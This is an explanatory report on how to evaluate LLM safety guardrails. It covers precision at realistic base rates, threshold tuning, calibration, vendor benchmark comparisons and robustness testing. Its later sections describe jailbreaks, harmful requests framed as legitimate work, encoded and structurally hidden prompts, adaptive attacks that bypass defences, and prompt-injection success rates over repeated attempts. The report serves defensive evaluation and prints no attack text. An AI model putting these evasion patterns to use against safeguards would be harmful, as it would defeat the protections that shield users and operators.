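Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful items than real traffic does. This hardly affects recall or the false alarm rate, since recall uses only the harmful items and the false alarm rate only the harmless ones, but it makes precision much higher than it would be in real traffic.

Suppose an application receives 100,000 messages, of which 0.5%, or 500, are harmful. The filter has a recall of 90%.

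| | False alarm rate of 2% | False alarm rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 450 | 450 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 50 |
| False alarms | 1,990 | 199 |
| Precision | 18% | 69% |

When harmful messages are rare, more than four in five of the messages a filter blocks can be harmless, even if its false alarm rate is only 2%. On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 acceptable items, the same filter would raise only 10 false alarms, and its precision would be 98%.

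So the team shouldn't copy precision from a test report. It should measure recall (R) on the harmful set and the false alarm rate (F) on ordinary traffic, estimate the share of real messages that are harmful (h), and combine them:

**precision = hR / (hR + (1 − h)F)**

F1 has the same weakness because it includes precision. In RabakBench, 76.6% of the items are unsafe. A filter that flagged every item would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 76.6% and an F1 of about 87%, which is higher than the average F1 of any of the 13 guardrails that Chua and colleagues tested. RabakBench is still useful for showing which languages a guardrail fails to cover, but its F1 scores are a poor measure of how many harmless messages a guardrail would block.

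Precision also depends on the false alarm rate, which is hard to measure when it is low. If the filter raises 2 false alarms on 1,000 ordinary messages, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.7%. In the example above, precision could then be anywhere from 38% to 89%. The sample of ordinary traffic should therefore be much larger than the harmful set, which is practical if reviewers read only the flagged messages.

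### Choosing a threshold

If the filter returns a score, the tester can calculate recall and the false alarm rate at every threshold and plot one against the other to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. IMDA suggests plotting this curve and looking at the area under it, which is high when the filter separates harmful from harmless items well. The area is useful for comparing filters, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold, which depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

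The table below uses the same 100,000 messages and an invented filter. The last three columns give the weighted error total, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, 50 or 500.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 10 | Cost if a miss counts as 50 | Cost if a miss counts as 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 96% | 5% | 20 | 4,975 | 5,175 | 5,975 | **14,975** |
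| 0.80 | 90% | 2% | 50 | 1,990 | 2,490 | **4,490** | 26,990 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 0.4% | 100 | 398 | **1,398** | 5,398 | 50,398 |
| 0.98 | 75% | 0.2% | 125 | 199 | 1,449 | 6,449 | 62,699 |

Few teams can quantify the harm of a miss exactly, but they can usually decide whether a particular trade-off is worthwhile. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 catches 30 more harmful messages and blocks 2,985 more harmless ones, or about 100 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Most people would accept that ratio to catch instructions on making a weapon, but not to catch mild swearing.

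This is also why the threshold may differ by category. IMDA advises lowering it for a category where the filter recognises harmful content but scores it too low to block, and suggests raising it where the false alarms involve mild or borderline content. Each category needs enough test items, though, or the team will fit its threshold to noise.

A team that can't agree on how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks can set a limit on false alarms instead. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* set the limit at under 2% of legitimate replies. It ranked the scores of 192 such replies and placed the threshold just above the fourth highest, so at most three would trigger an alert. It fixed this rule before collecting the data and applied it without using the attack results. The method is simple and hard to manipulate, but three alerts in 192 are still compatible with an actual false alarm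 rate of about 4.5%.

The resulting threshold works only for the model that produced the scores. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. These models aren't safety filters, but their thresholds for a 2% false alarm rate differed by more than a factor of three.

### Calibration

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the filter is right. Calibration is separate from how well the filter ranks items. A filter that gave every harmful item 0.52 and every harmless one 0.51 would rank them perfectly, but its scores would be useless as probabilities.

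The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a filter gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 58 are right. The gaps are 15 and 2 points, so the ECE is 8.5 points.

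Guard models tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 public datasets. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on answers, and several gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts, but its ECE was 34.9%.

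More recent models are not clearly better calibrated. In tests by Lek and colleagues, average ECE ranged from 8.75% to about 26%. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest, followed by Llama Guard 3, which dates from 2024. Calibration also affected which model seemed best. On ToxicChat, a public dataset of real user prompts, the largest version of Qwen3Guard ranked harmful prompts better than LLaDA-Guard did. But at the default threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 69%, compared with 78% for LLaDA-Guard. A buyer who kept the default might reject a model that needed only a different threshold.

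Some guard models produce scores that leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict with one that gives only a label. For the reasoning model, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when the false alarm rate had to stay at 1%. A team that needs a very low false alarm rate should check the spread of scores before choosing a product.

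Poor calibration is often fixable. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by one number, chosen on labelled development data, before converting them to probabilities. In the same study it cut the label-only model's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve the ROC curve or help the filter recognise anything new.

Better calibration matters most when the application does more than block or allow. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a policy in which the guardrail decided alone only when it was confident and passed everything else to a person or a stronger model. The guardrail handled about three quarters of the test examples itself with calibration training, and about two fifths without it.

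Calibration also depends on how common harmful content is. Lek and colleagues convert LLaDA-Guard's scores to probabilities assuming that harmful and harmless text are equally common. If that assumption holds, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is harmful. In traffic where only 0.5% of messages are harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4%.

That can still be enough to justify blocking. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to block whenever the probability of harm is above 1/(k + 1). When k is 50, the limit is about 2%, which corresponds to a score of about 0.8 in this traffic. The threshold table above gives the same answer for that value of k. A developer with well-calibrated scores can recalculate the threshold when the traffic or the relative severity of the errors changes, without labelling a new set of harmful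 items.

### Delay and cost

A report on accuracy should also state how much delay the guardrail adds. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, although Lek and colleagues tested some outside that range. Models of this size need a graphics processor to respond at a usable speed and can take seconds on an ordinary processor. The tester should measure delay on the hardware the application will use, with messages of realistic length and at the busiest expected load. An average hides the worst delays, so the report should give the median and the 99th percentile, which is the delay that only one message in a hundred exceeds.

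The running cost includes reviewers' time as well as computing. If each flagged message takes a minute to review, the filter with a 2% false alarm rate creates about 41 hours of work per 100,000 messages, and the one with a 0.2% rate creates about 11.

When two filters have similar accuracy, it is reasonable to choose between them on delay and cost. If one catches 138 of 150 harmful items and takes a second per item, while the other catches 135 and takes a twentieth of a second, the difference in recall could easily be due to chance, but users will notice the difference in delay.

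## What comparisons of guardrail products have found

Published comparisons differ on which guardrail is best. Testers define harm differently, use different harmless text, and often run products at settings that make some block far more than others. Many testers also sell guardrails, language models or security services.

### Catching more by blocking more

The Unit 42 study described earlier put 1,000 harmless prompts through the three cloud platforms as well as its 123 jailbreaks. The harmless prompts included encyclopedia questions, maths problems, code to review and descriptions of images. With every filter on its strictest setting, the input filters gave these results:

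| | Jailbreaks blocked (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 114 (93%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 2 did best on this data, since Platform 3 blocked only 2 more jailbreaks but 125 more harmless prompts. Platform 1's recall may be slightly higher than the table shows, because Unit 42 reports that the platform blocked 65 jailbreaks and missed 51, a total of 116, which is fewer than were tested.

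Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were maths problems and 25 were code reviews. At its strictest setting, the only one Unit 42 tested, it would be a poor filter for a maths tutor but might raise few false alarms for the healthcare subsidy chatbot. A milder setting might have avoided many of the 131 false alarms without losing much recall.

Unit 42 also tested the output filters with the input filters switched off. This test gives the share of harmful answers that each platform's output filters missed, which can't be calculated from the counts of blocked answers quoted earlier. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks and answered the other 14 harmfully. The output filters stopped 9 of those 14 answers on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3, so they missed 36%, 7% and 43%. Fourteen answers are too few to rank the platforms reliably.

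Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, sells its own products for protecting AI systems. The study doesn't name the three platforms, so a buyer can't use it to choose between them.

A much larger comparison shows the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 prompts. The researchers ranked the models by recall, arguing that a miss is worse than a false alarm. All three work for Domyn, an AI company with no model in the test.

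The table shows six of the models. Qwen Guard can label a prompt "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. It appears twice because Harsh and colleagues scored it once counting "controversial" as safe and once counting it as unsafe.

| Model | Parameters | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 4 billion | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77% | 31% |
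| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 25% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4 billion | 47% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 7% |

The paper doesn't list false alarm rates, but they follow from its recall and precision figures. (A chart in the paper implies higher rates for most models, including 39% for Nemotron, but it doesn't match the accuracy figures in the paper's own tables.)

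Ranking guardrails by recall alone favors models that block more. Qwen Guard came first in the official ranking, but it flagged nearly half of the safe prompts. It would have come tenth if its "controversial" label had been counted as safe. Even at that setting, it caught more unsafe prompts than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard, and raised no more false alarms than any of them.

Harsh and colleagues also conclude that larger models aren't safer, because they found almost no correlation between size and recall. That is weak evidence, since the 14 models had very different false alarm rates. A large model may have had low recall only because its developers set it to block less.

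### Whose definition of harm

All of the safe prompts in that test, and 73% of the unsafe ones, came from a collection of web text called RealToxicityPrompts. Google's Perspective API scored each of these prompts and the text that originally followed it, and the prompt was labeled unsafe if the average score was above 0.5. The guard models judged only the prompts. The false alarm rates in the table therefore measure disagreement with another classifier, on web text rather than messages sent to a chatbot.

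Harsh and colleagues tried other cut-offs for counting an item as unsafe. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of unsafe items from 91% to 24%. Qwen Guard's precision fell from 97% to 34%, even though its verdicts stayed the same.

Llama Guard 4 did badly overall mainly because it caught only 22% of the unsafe prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. On StrongREJECT, a set of requests that a model should refuse, it caught 93%, while Qwen Guard caught 55%. A buyer who cares mostly about such requests would rank Llama Guard 4 above Qwen Guard, reversing their overall order, though the StrongREJECT figures come from only 154 prompts.

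Products score differently partly because their policies cover different content. Llama Guard 4, for example, caught 12% of profanity, but White Circle's *CircleGuardBench*, a public leaderboard that also compares suppliers' categories, lists no profanity category for Llama Guard. The low score matters only to buyers who want to block swearing, and they need a different product or an extra word list.

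Some newer guardrails have no fixed categories. gpt-oss-safeguard labels content under whatever policy the user provides, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. Its 25% recall therefore reflects both the model and the policy prompts that Harsh and colleagues gave it. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2026) describe another such model in *DynaGuard*.

Guardrails show larger gaps when tested against policies for particular professions. For *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents covering eight fields, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules, then had language models with few safety restrictions write examples that broke each rule. For each violation, they also generated a harmless example on the same subject. They later published the dataset as *PolyGuard*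 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

They tested 19 guardrails, including commercial filters from Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The table gives recall for five of the 19 in four areas.

| | Social media messages | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 13% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 28% | 53% | 33% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55% | 61% | 66% | 76% |
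| WildGuard | 85% | 77% | 64% | 86% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 82% | 86% | 74% | 90% |

Azure's filter caught no finance violations. Microsoft built it mainly to detect hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so there was no obvious reason to expect it to flag a question about insider trading. The results show a gap in coverage that a bank would need to know about before relying on the filter.

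High recall can still be misleading here. Llama Guard 2 had the highest recall of all 19 on law, at 87%, but its F1 was only 62%. If a test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, as the paired examples suggest, the false alarm rate follows from recall (R) and F1:

**false alarm rate = 2R / F1 − R − 1**

This gives about 92% for Llama Guard 2 on law, where it flagged almost everything, harmless or not. The same calculation gives Granite Guardian (3B) about 4% on finance but 48% on social media messages, so a model that does well in one field may be unusable in another.

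The main limitation of this dataset is that language models wrote its examples. The matched pairs are also deliberately difficult, so false alarm rates on ordinary traffic should be lower. Two authors are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company, but none of its products was among the 19.

### What the leaderboards measure

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has no product of its own to promote, built GuardBench. The benchmark combines 40 datasets, five of them new, and covers English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places, with a best score of 86%. The other models in the top ten, from Nvidia and Meta, scored between 76% and 82%.

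IBM's article gives one percentage per model, without separate rates for misses and false alarms. The 40 datasets also don't share one definition of harm. Harsh and colleagues note that GuardBench's creators acknowledged that no taxonomy is generally accepted. A model that leads by a few points overall could easily lose that lead, or fall behind, on the few datasets closest to a buyer's policy. Granite Guardian ranked fifth by recall and second by accuracy in the test by Harsh and colleagues.

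CircleGuardBench covers 17 categories of harm and includes requests reworded to evade a filter. Three language models, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, judged each response, and White Circle removed any response they disagreed on. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also removes many of the borderline cases on which guardrails differ most.

The leaderboard combines accuracy and speed in one score. It multiplies a model's F1 scores together, then reduces the result for moderation errors and slow responses. The slowest models keep 70% of their accuracy score. For example, one of the slowest models, with an F1 of 0.95 on two tests and no other errors, would score 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.63. A fast model with an F1 of 0.80 on both tests and no other errors would score 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, and would rank higher despite being much less accurate.

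That order could be right for a voice assistant, but it would be a poor one for an application whose users already wait ten seconds for an answer. White Circle also has a direct interest in the results, because it released the leaderboard alongside two of its own guard models, which it says beat ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics.

In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis says that no common standard exists for evaluating guardrails and calls its own comparison exploratory. It ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which publishes guard models, but says it did the analysis independently.

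### Decision models and conventional guardrails

Decision models read a text and a question in one pass and return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Jev, the filter in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, is a decision model. Its supplier claims response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and charges about 4 cents per million input tokens, according to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*.

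Red Hat, which sells a platform for running AI applications, published a comparison of Jev with its own guardrails in October 2026. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) covers safety performance, cost and delay. In practice, a developer chooses between the flexibility of a language-model judge and the reliability and portability of conventional guardrails.

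Comparison results depend partly on how the tester words the question. Tech Trenches describes an engineer's test on 130 computer commands, in which splitting one vague question into several precise ones cut Jev's false alarm rate from 14.5% to 1.8%. Results also depend on the threshold, and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, reports that people often leave it at the default of 0.50 without checking whether that suits their task. A decision model with a carelessly worded question and an untuned threshold could lose to a conventional filter whose developers had spent months adjusting it.

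Abnormal AI's *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* shows how much the operating point can change a result. Abnormal sells email security and was testing possible components for its own business, not chatbot guardrails. It tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails based on difficult real cases. Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API did well for their price on a combined score for three tasks.

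Abnormal then measured how many attacks each model caught when 99% of the emails it flagged had to be real attacks. Most models, including every open model that Abnormal hosted itself, caught only a small fraction. OpenAI's Decisions API still caught most of the attacks that a leading language model caught, at much lower cost. This second test is more useful to Abnormal because the company removes flagged emails from customers' inboxes and must avoid removing many legitimate ones.

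### Running a fair comparison

A buyer can draw up a shortlist from published results and public datasets. *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (Geada, 2026) describes Red Hat's EvalHub, which runs a guardrail configuration against large public sets of risky prompts. The buyer then tests the shortlisted products on its own traffic.

Every guardrail product in a comparison should receive the same text, labelled according to the buyer's policy. The text should include any retrieved documents or earlier messages the product would receive in use.

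The buyer then lists each rule in that policy beside the category in each product that ought to cover it. The buyer should switch off categories that match no rule, since they can only add false alarms, and give the same written policy to every product that accepts one. If a product has no suitable category for a rule, its misses still count, but the buyer should record them separately because a custom rule might fix them. For the chatbot that must not give medical advice, White Circle lists a category for specialised advice in Llama Guard and one for health in Google's moderation service, but neither in OpenAI's. The buyer should also read each category's definition, because a matching name alone is weak evidence that the category covers the rule.

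Next, the buyer decides what false alarm rate is acceptable for the application and adjusts every product to that rate before comparing recall. Suppose two products, A and B, each classify 200 harmful messages and 5,000 ordinary ones.

| | Harmful messages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A at its default threshold | 180 (90%) | 200 (4%) |
| B at its default threshold | 160 (80%) | 25 (0.5%) |
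| A with its threshold raised | 140 (70%) | 25 (0.5%) |

At the default thresholds, A seems better at catching harm. But if the application can tolerate false alarms on only 0.5% of ordinary messages, B catches 20 more harmful messages than A. A might do better again at 4%, so the buyer should choose the false alarm rate based on the application's needs, not on the rate the first product produces. The buyer should then adjust the thresholds on development data and do the final count on the held-out set.

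Kang and colleagues point out that many commercial services, including Azure's and Amazon's, don't expose a score, so buyers can't adjust them this way. If only one product can't be adjusted, the buyer can measure its false alarm rate and set the others to match. If neither of two products can be adjusted, and one has better recall but more false alarms, the buyer has to weigh the two kinds of error as described earlier.

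The simplest way for a buyer to account for delay is to drop any product that is too slow for the application and compare the rest on accuracy, so that a fast response can't make up for missed harm.

Because both products classify the same messages, the buyer should compare them message by message. Suppose that at the same false alarm rate, A and B both catch 130 of the 200 harmful messages and both miss 30. B alone catches another 30, and A alone catches 10. Only those last 40 messages distinguish the two. If the products were equally good, each of the 40 would be equally likely to be caught by A or by B, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time. This calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 2%, understating the evidence that the products differ.

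By the same method, the difference between the output filters Unit 42 tested on Platforms 2 and 3 could be due to chance. Platform 2 missed 1 harmful answer and Platform 3 missed 6, all in response to different prompts. Assuming the same 14 prompts produced harmful answers on both platforms, two equally good filters would produce a split at least this uneven 12.5% of the time.

Paired tests require the verdict on every item, but suppliers rarely publish more than totals. *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark by Hu at the Illinois Institute of Technology, combines seven public datasets and releases the individual decisions of six general-purpose language models and four guard models on the same items.

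The buyer should keep the same kind of record, with each product's verdict and score for every item. The record should also include the test date, the exact product version, the threshold, the active categories and the policy text. The version matters because versions of the same product can perform very differently. On examples based on Europe's data protection law, Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of violations and Llama Guard 4 caught 3%.

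## How guardrails hold up against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is a message written to get past a guardrail or make the model misbehave. Most product comparisons use fixed collections of prompts, many of them public, so they are a poor measure of how well a guardrail works against someone who is trying to beat it. Guardrails often do much worse on unfamiliar attacks, and worse still when the attacker can keep trying.

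### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts. He took 1,300 from public collections and created the other 145 for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as legitimate work, such as academic research or corporate security.

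Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that testers should judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalise to new prompts, and suggests that some suppliers may have trained their models on the public ones.

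Error rates also varied a lot by type of prompt. Across all ten models, 96.8% of verdicts on the requests with a business setting were wrong, and no model caught more than a quarter of these requests. On JailbreakBench, a public set of mostly direct harmful requests, 9% to 28% of verdicts were wrong, depending on the category. On collections of older jailbreaks, about 55% were wrong.

### Did the benchmarks leak?

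Leaked test prompts could explain a drop like Qwen3Guard's, but so could several other factors, including the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets. The paper's counts are consistent with a public set of 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and a new set of 135 harmful and 10 harmless. (The paper's counts by source total 100 prompts too many, but its counts by category add up correctly.) A guard that allows almost everything will score much better on the public set, even if it is equally bad at spotting harm in both.

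The overall rates Young reports for harmful and harmless prompts allow an estimate of each model's drop on harmful prompts alone. The estimate is a range because it depends on how many of the 10 new harmless prompts the model judged correctly. A negative number means the model did better on the new prompts.

| | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Reported drop (points) | Drop on harmful prompts alone (points) |
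|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

Llama Guard's 26-point drop almost disappears. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its public score was higher only because it allowed nearly all of the harmless prompts in the public set. Qwen3Guard's drop is as large as before, so it needs another explanation.

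The small size of the new set is not enough to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, which is far larger than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the 145 prompts. But the small sample does make the ranking of models on new prompts unreliable, since the two Granite models in the table differ by only four correct verdicts.

A better explanation is that the new prompts were harder. Young acknowledges choosing attack styles that seemed likely to work. Some of the labels are also debatable. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (kappa of 0.89), but their agreement doesn't mean that each guard's policy forbids the same things. Some of the prompts only try to persuade a business to bend its rules, which a general safety model has little reason to flag. Others are borderline questions with an obvious innocent reading.

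The public set has a similar problem. About 700 of its 800 harmful prompts came from two collections of jailbreaks. Llama Guard isn't designed to detect jailbreaks (PromptGuard is), so it may have missed many of these prompts. This would lower its score on the public set and could hide a real weakness on new prompts.

Young accepts that the study can't prove leakage. Proving it would require either examining the suppliers' training data or testing with new prompts that match the public ones in topic, style and difficulty.

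*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that a guard can look better than it is on public data even if no test prompt has leaked into its training. Fomin used 18 datasets to train classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. On unseen prompts from datasets used in training, one classifier scored a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time (an area under the ROC curve of 0.996). When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, this fell to 91.2%, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

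The classifier had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Some datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text, such as company emails, so a classifier can infer the right answer from features like email formatting. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. A supplier can therefore truthfully tell a buyer that it never trained on the test prompts and still report a result that won't hold on other data.

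Fomin's classifiers work differently from Qwen3Guard, and their accuracy fell by at most 25 points on any one dataset with an official test set. Qwen3Guard's drop may therefore have come from a combination of harder prompts, reliance on dataset-specific patterns, and leakage, but Young's data can't be used to separate these causes.

### A small drop can be misleading

A small drop, whatever its cause, isn't a good reason to choose a guardrail, because a guard that blocked prompts at random would show no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, for example, blocked about half of the harmful prompts in each set. It also wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones, while Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked at most 9%.

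A fair comparison would again start by setting the guardrails to the same false alarm rate. That requires many new harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks, and Young had only 10.

The same caution applies to Young's finding that smaller models can do better than larger ones from the same supplier. Llama Guard 3's 1B version was 59.9% accurate, compared with 48.4% for the 8B version. But about two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, which favours models that block more, and the 1B version got 36% of the harmless prompts wrong.

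### When the guard doesn't give a verdict

Two models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself produces harmful text. But in most applications users never see the guard's text, so the greater danger is that the application's code can't handle it.

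How an application handles guardrail responses that it can't read as a verdict can greatly change how many harmful prompts it stops. Young reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The scoring program presumably couldn't read the other 38% of responses as either verdict. If so, an application that blocks prompts when the verdict is unclear would stop 87.5% of the harmful ones, while an application that allows them would stop about half. Testers should therefore send the application some unreadable verdicts to see what it does, and report unreadable verdicts separately from misses.

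A guard's accuracy can also depend on the instructions it is given. Young tried seven instruction templates on five of the models. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed within one point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A poor result for a product may only mean that the tester set it up badly.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

Young used a fixed test, in which every guard receives the same prompts and nobody changes them in response to the verdicts. In an adaptive test, a person or program uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one.

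A fixed test tends to overstate robustness, even if all of its prompts are new, because it measures the guard's average catch rate, while an attacker can concentrate on whatever the guard handles worst. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) presents a fast guardrail of the same name. At its default threshold, the guard caught all 60 harmful prompts with added machine-generated noise and all 100 encoded ones, but none of the 60 that hid the request through their structure. Its recall over all 220 prompts was 73%, which overstates how well it would hold up against an attacker who had discovered the third type.

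Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught every prompt of all three types. That setting is only practical if ordinary messages almost always score below 0.03. Even then, it might not catch a fourth type that nobody has tried.

Many defences that did well against fixed lists of attacks have failed adaptive tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that bypass published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. According to Fomin, the attacks bypassed twelve defences.

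The result of an adaptive test depends on what the attacker knows. An ordinary user may see only whether the application answered. Someone with access to the guard's scores can tell when an attempt is closer to getting past the guard, and anyone can download an open guard model and practise attacks on it privately. The test report should say which of these conditions applied, how many attempts the attacker had, and how skilled the attacker was, because a low success rate can result from a weak attack as well as a strong guardrail.

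Adaptive tests are harder to repeat than fixed ones, and harder to apply in exactly the same way to two products. Fixed tests are still better for checking that an old weakness hasn't returned. They can also reveal failures that involve no attacker, such as a filter that performs badly on an unfamiliar kind of document.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still add up to a high risk. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

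**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

If each attempt to get past a guardrail has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the success rate is 0.1%, that chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. If an automated attempt costs one cent, 1,000 attempts cost 10 dollars, so a success rate of 0.1% may not deter anyone unless the application also limits how often people can try.

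Anthropic's figures on prompt injection against AI agents allow a rough check of the formula. Its *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. For 100 attempts at a 0.1% success rate, the formula predicts about 10%. However, a single-attempt rate as low as 0.05% would also round to 0.1%, and the formula would then predict about 5%.

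Other published results differ more clearly from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan test for three different numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success predicted by the formula |
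|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | about 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The tests weren't all the same, so the table is a check on the formula rather than a ranking of the models.

The formula predicts too much success, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is 1%, from which the formula predicts 63% success after 100 attempts. But attackers would succeed in about 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 43% overall. An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect, raising the success rate. A tester should therefore measure success after several numbers of attempts, such as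 1, 10 and 100, instead of calculating it from the success rate for a single attempt.

These figures measure a model together with its supplier's own defences, so they don't show how well another supplier's filter would protect a different model. Measuring that requires running the same adaptive attack on that model with and without the filter.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with and without its safeguards, giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of web-browsing environments. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The original safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per test. Improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%.

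How much guardrails help also depends on the application. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. More recent models are harder to attack. The Decoder reports that the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5. But Opus 5's attack success rate of zero in browser tests applies only to products that run Auto Mode, which scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions.

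### What a failed attack is worth

When every attack in a test fails, that is evidence that the guardrails work, but its strength depends on the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should shift beliefs. Suppose a system's failure rate is either 1%, which would be unacceptable, or 0.5%, which would be acceptable. Each harmless response makes the lower rate slightly more likely. After 138 independent prompts without a failure, the odds in favour of the lower rate have doubled, and after 458 they are ten times their starting value.

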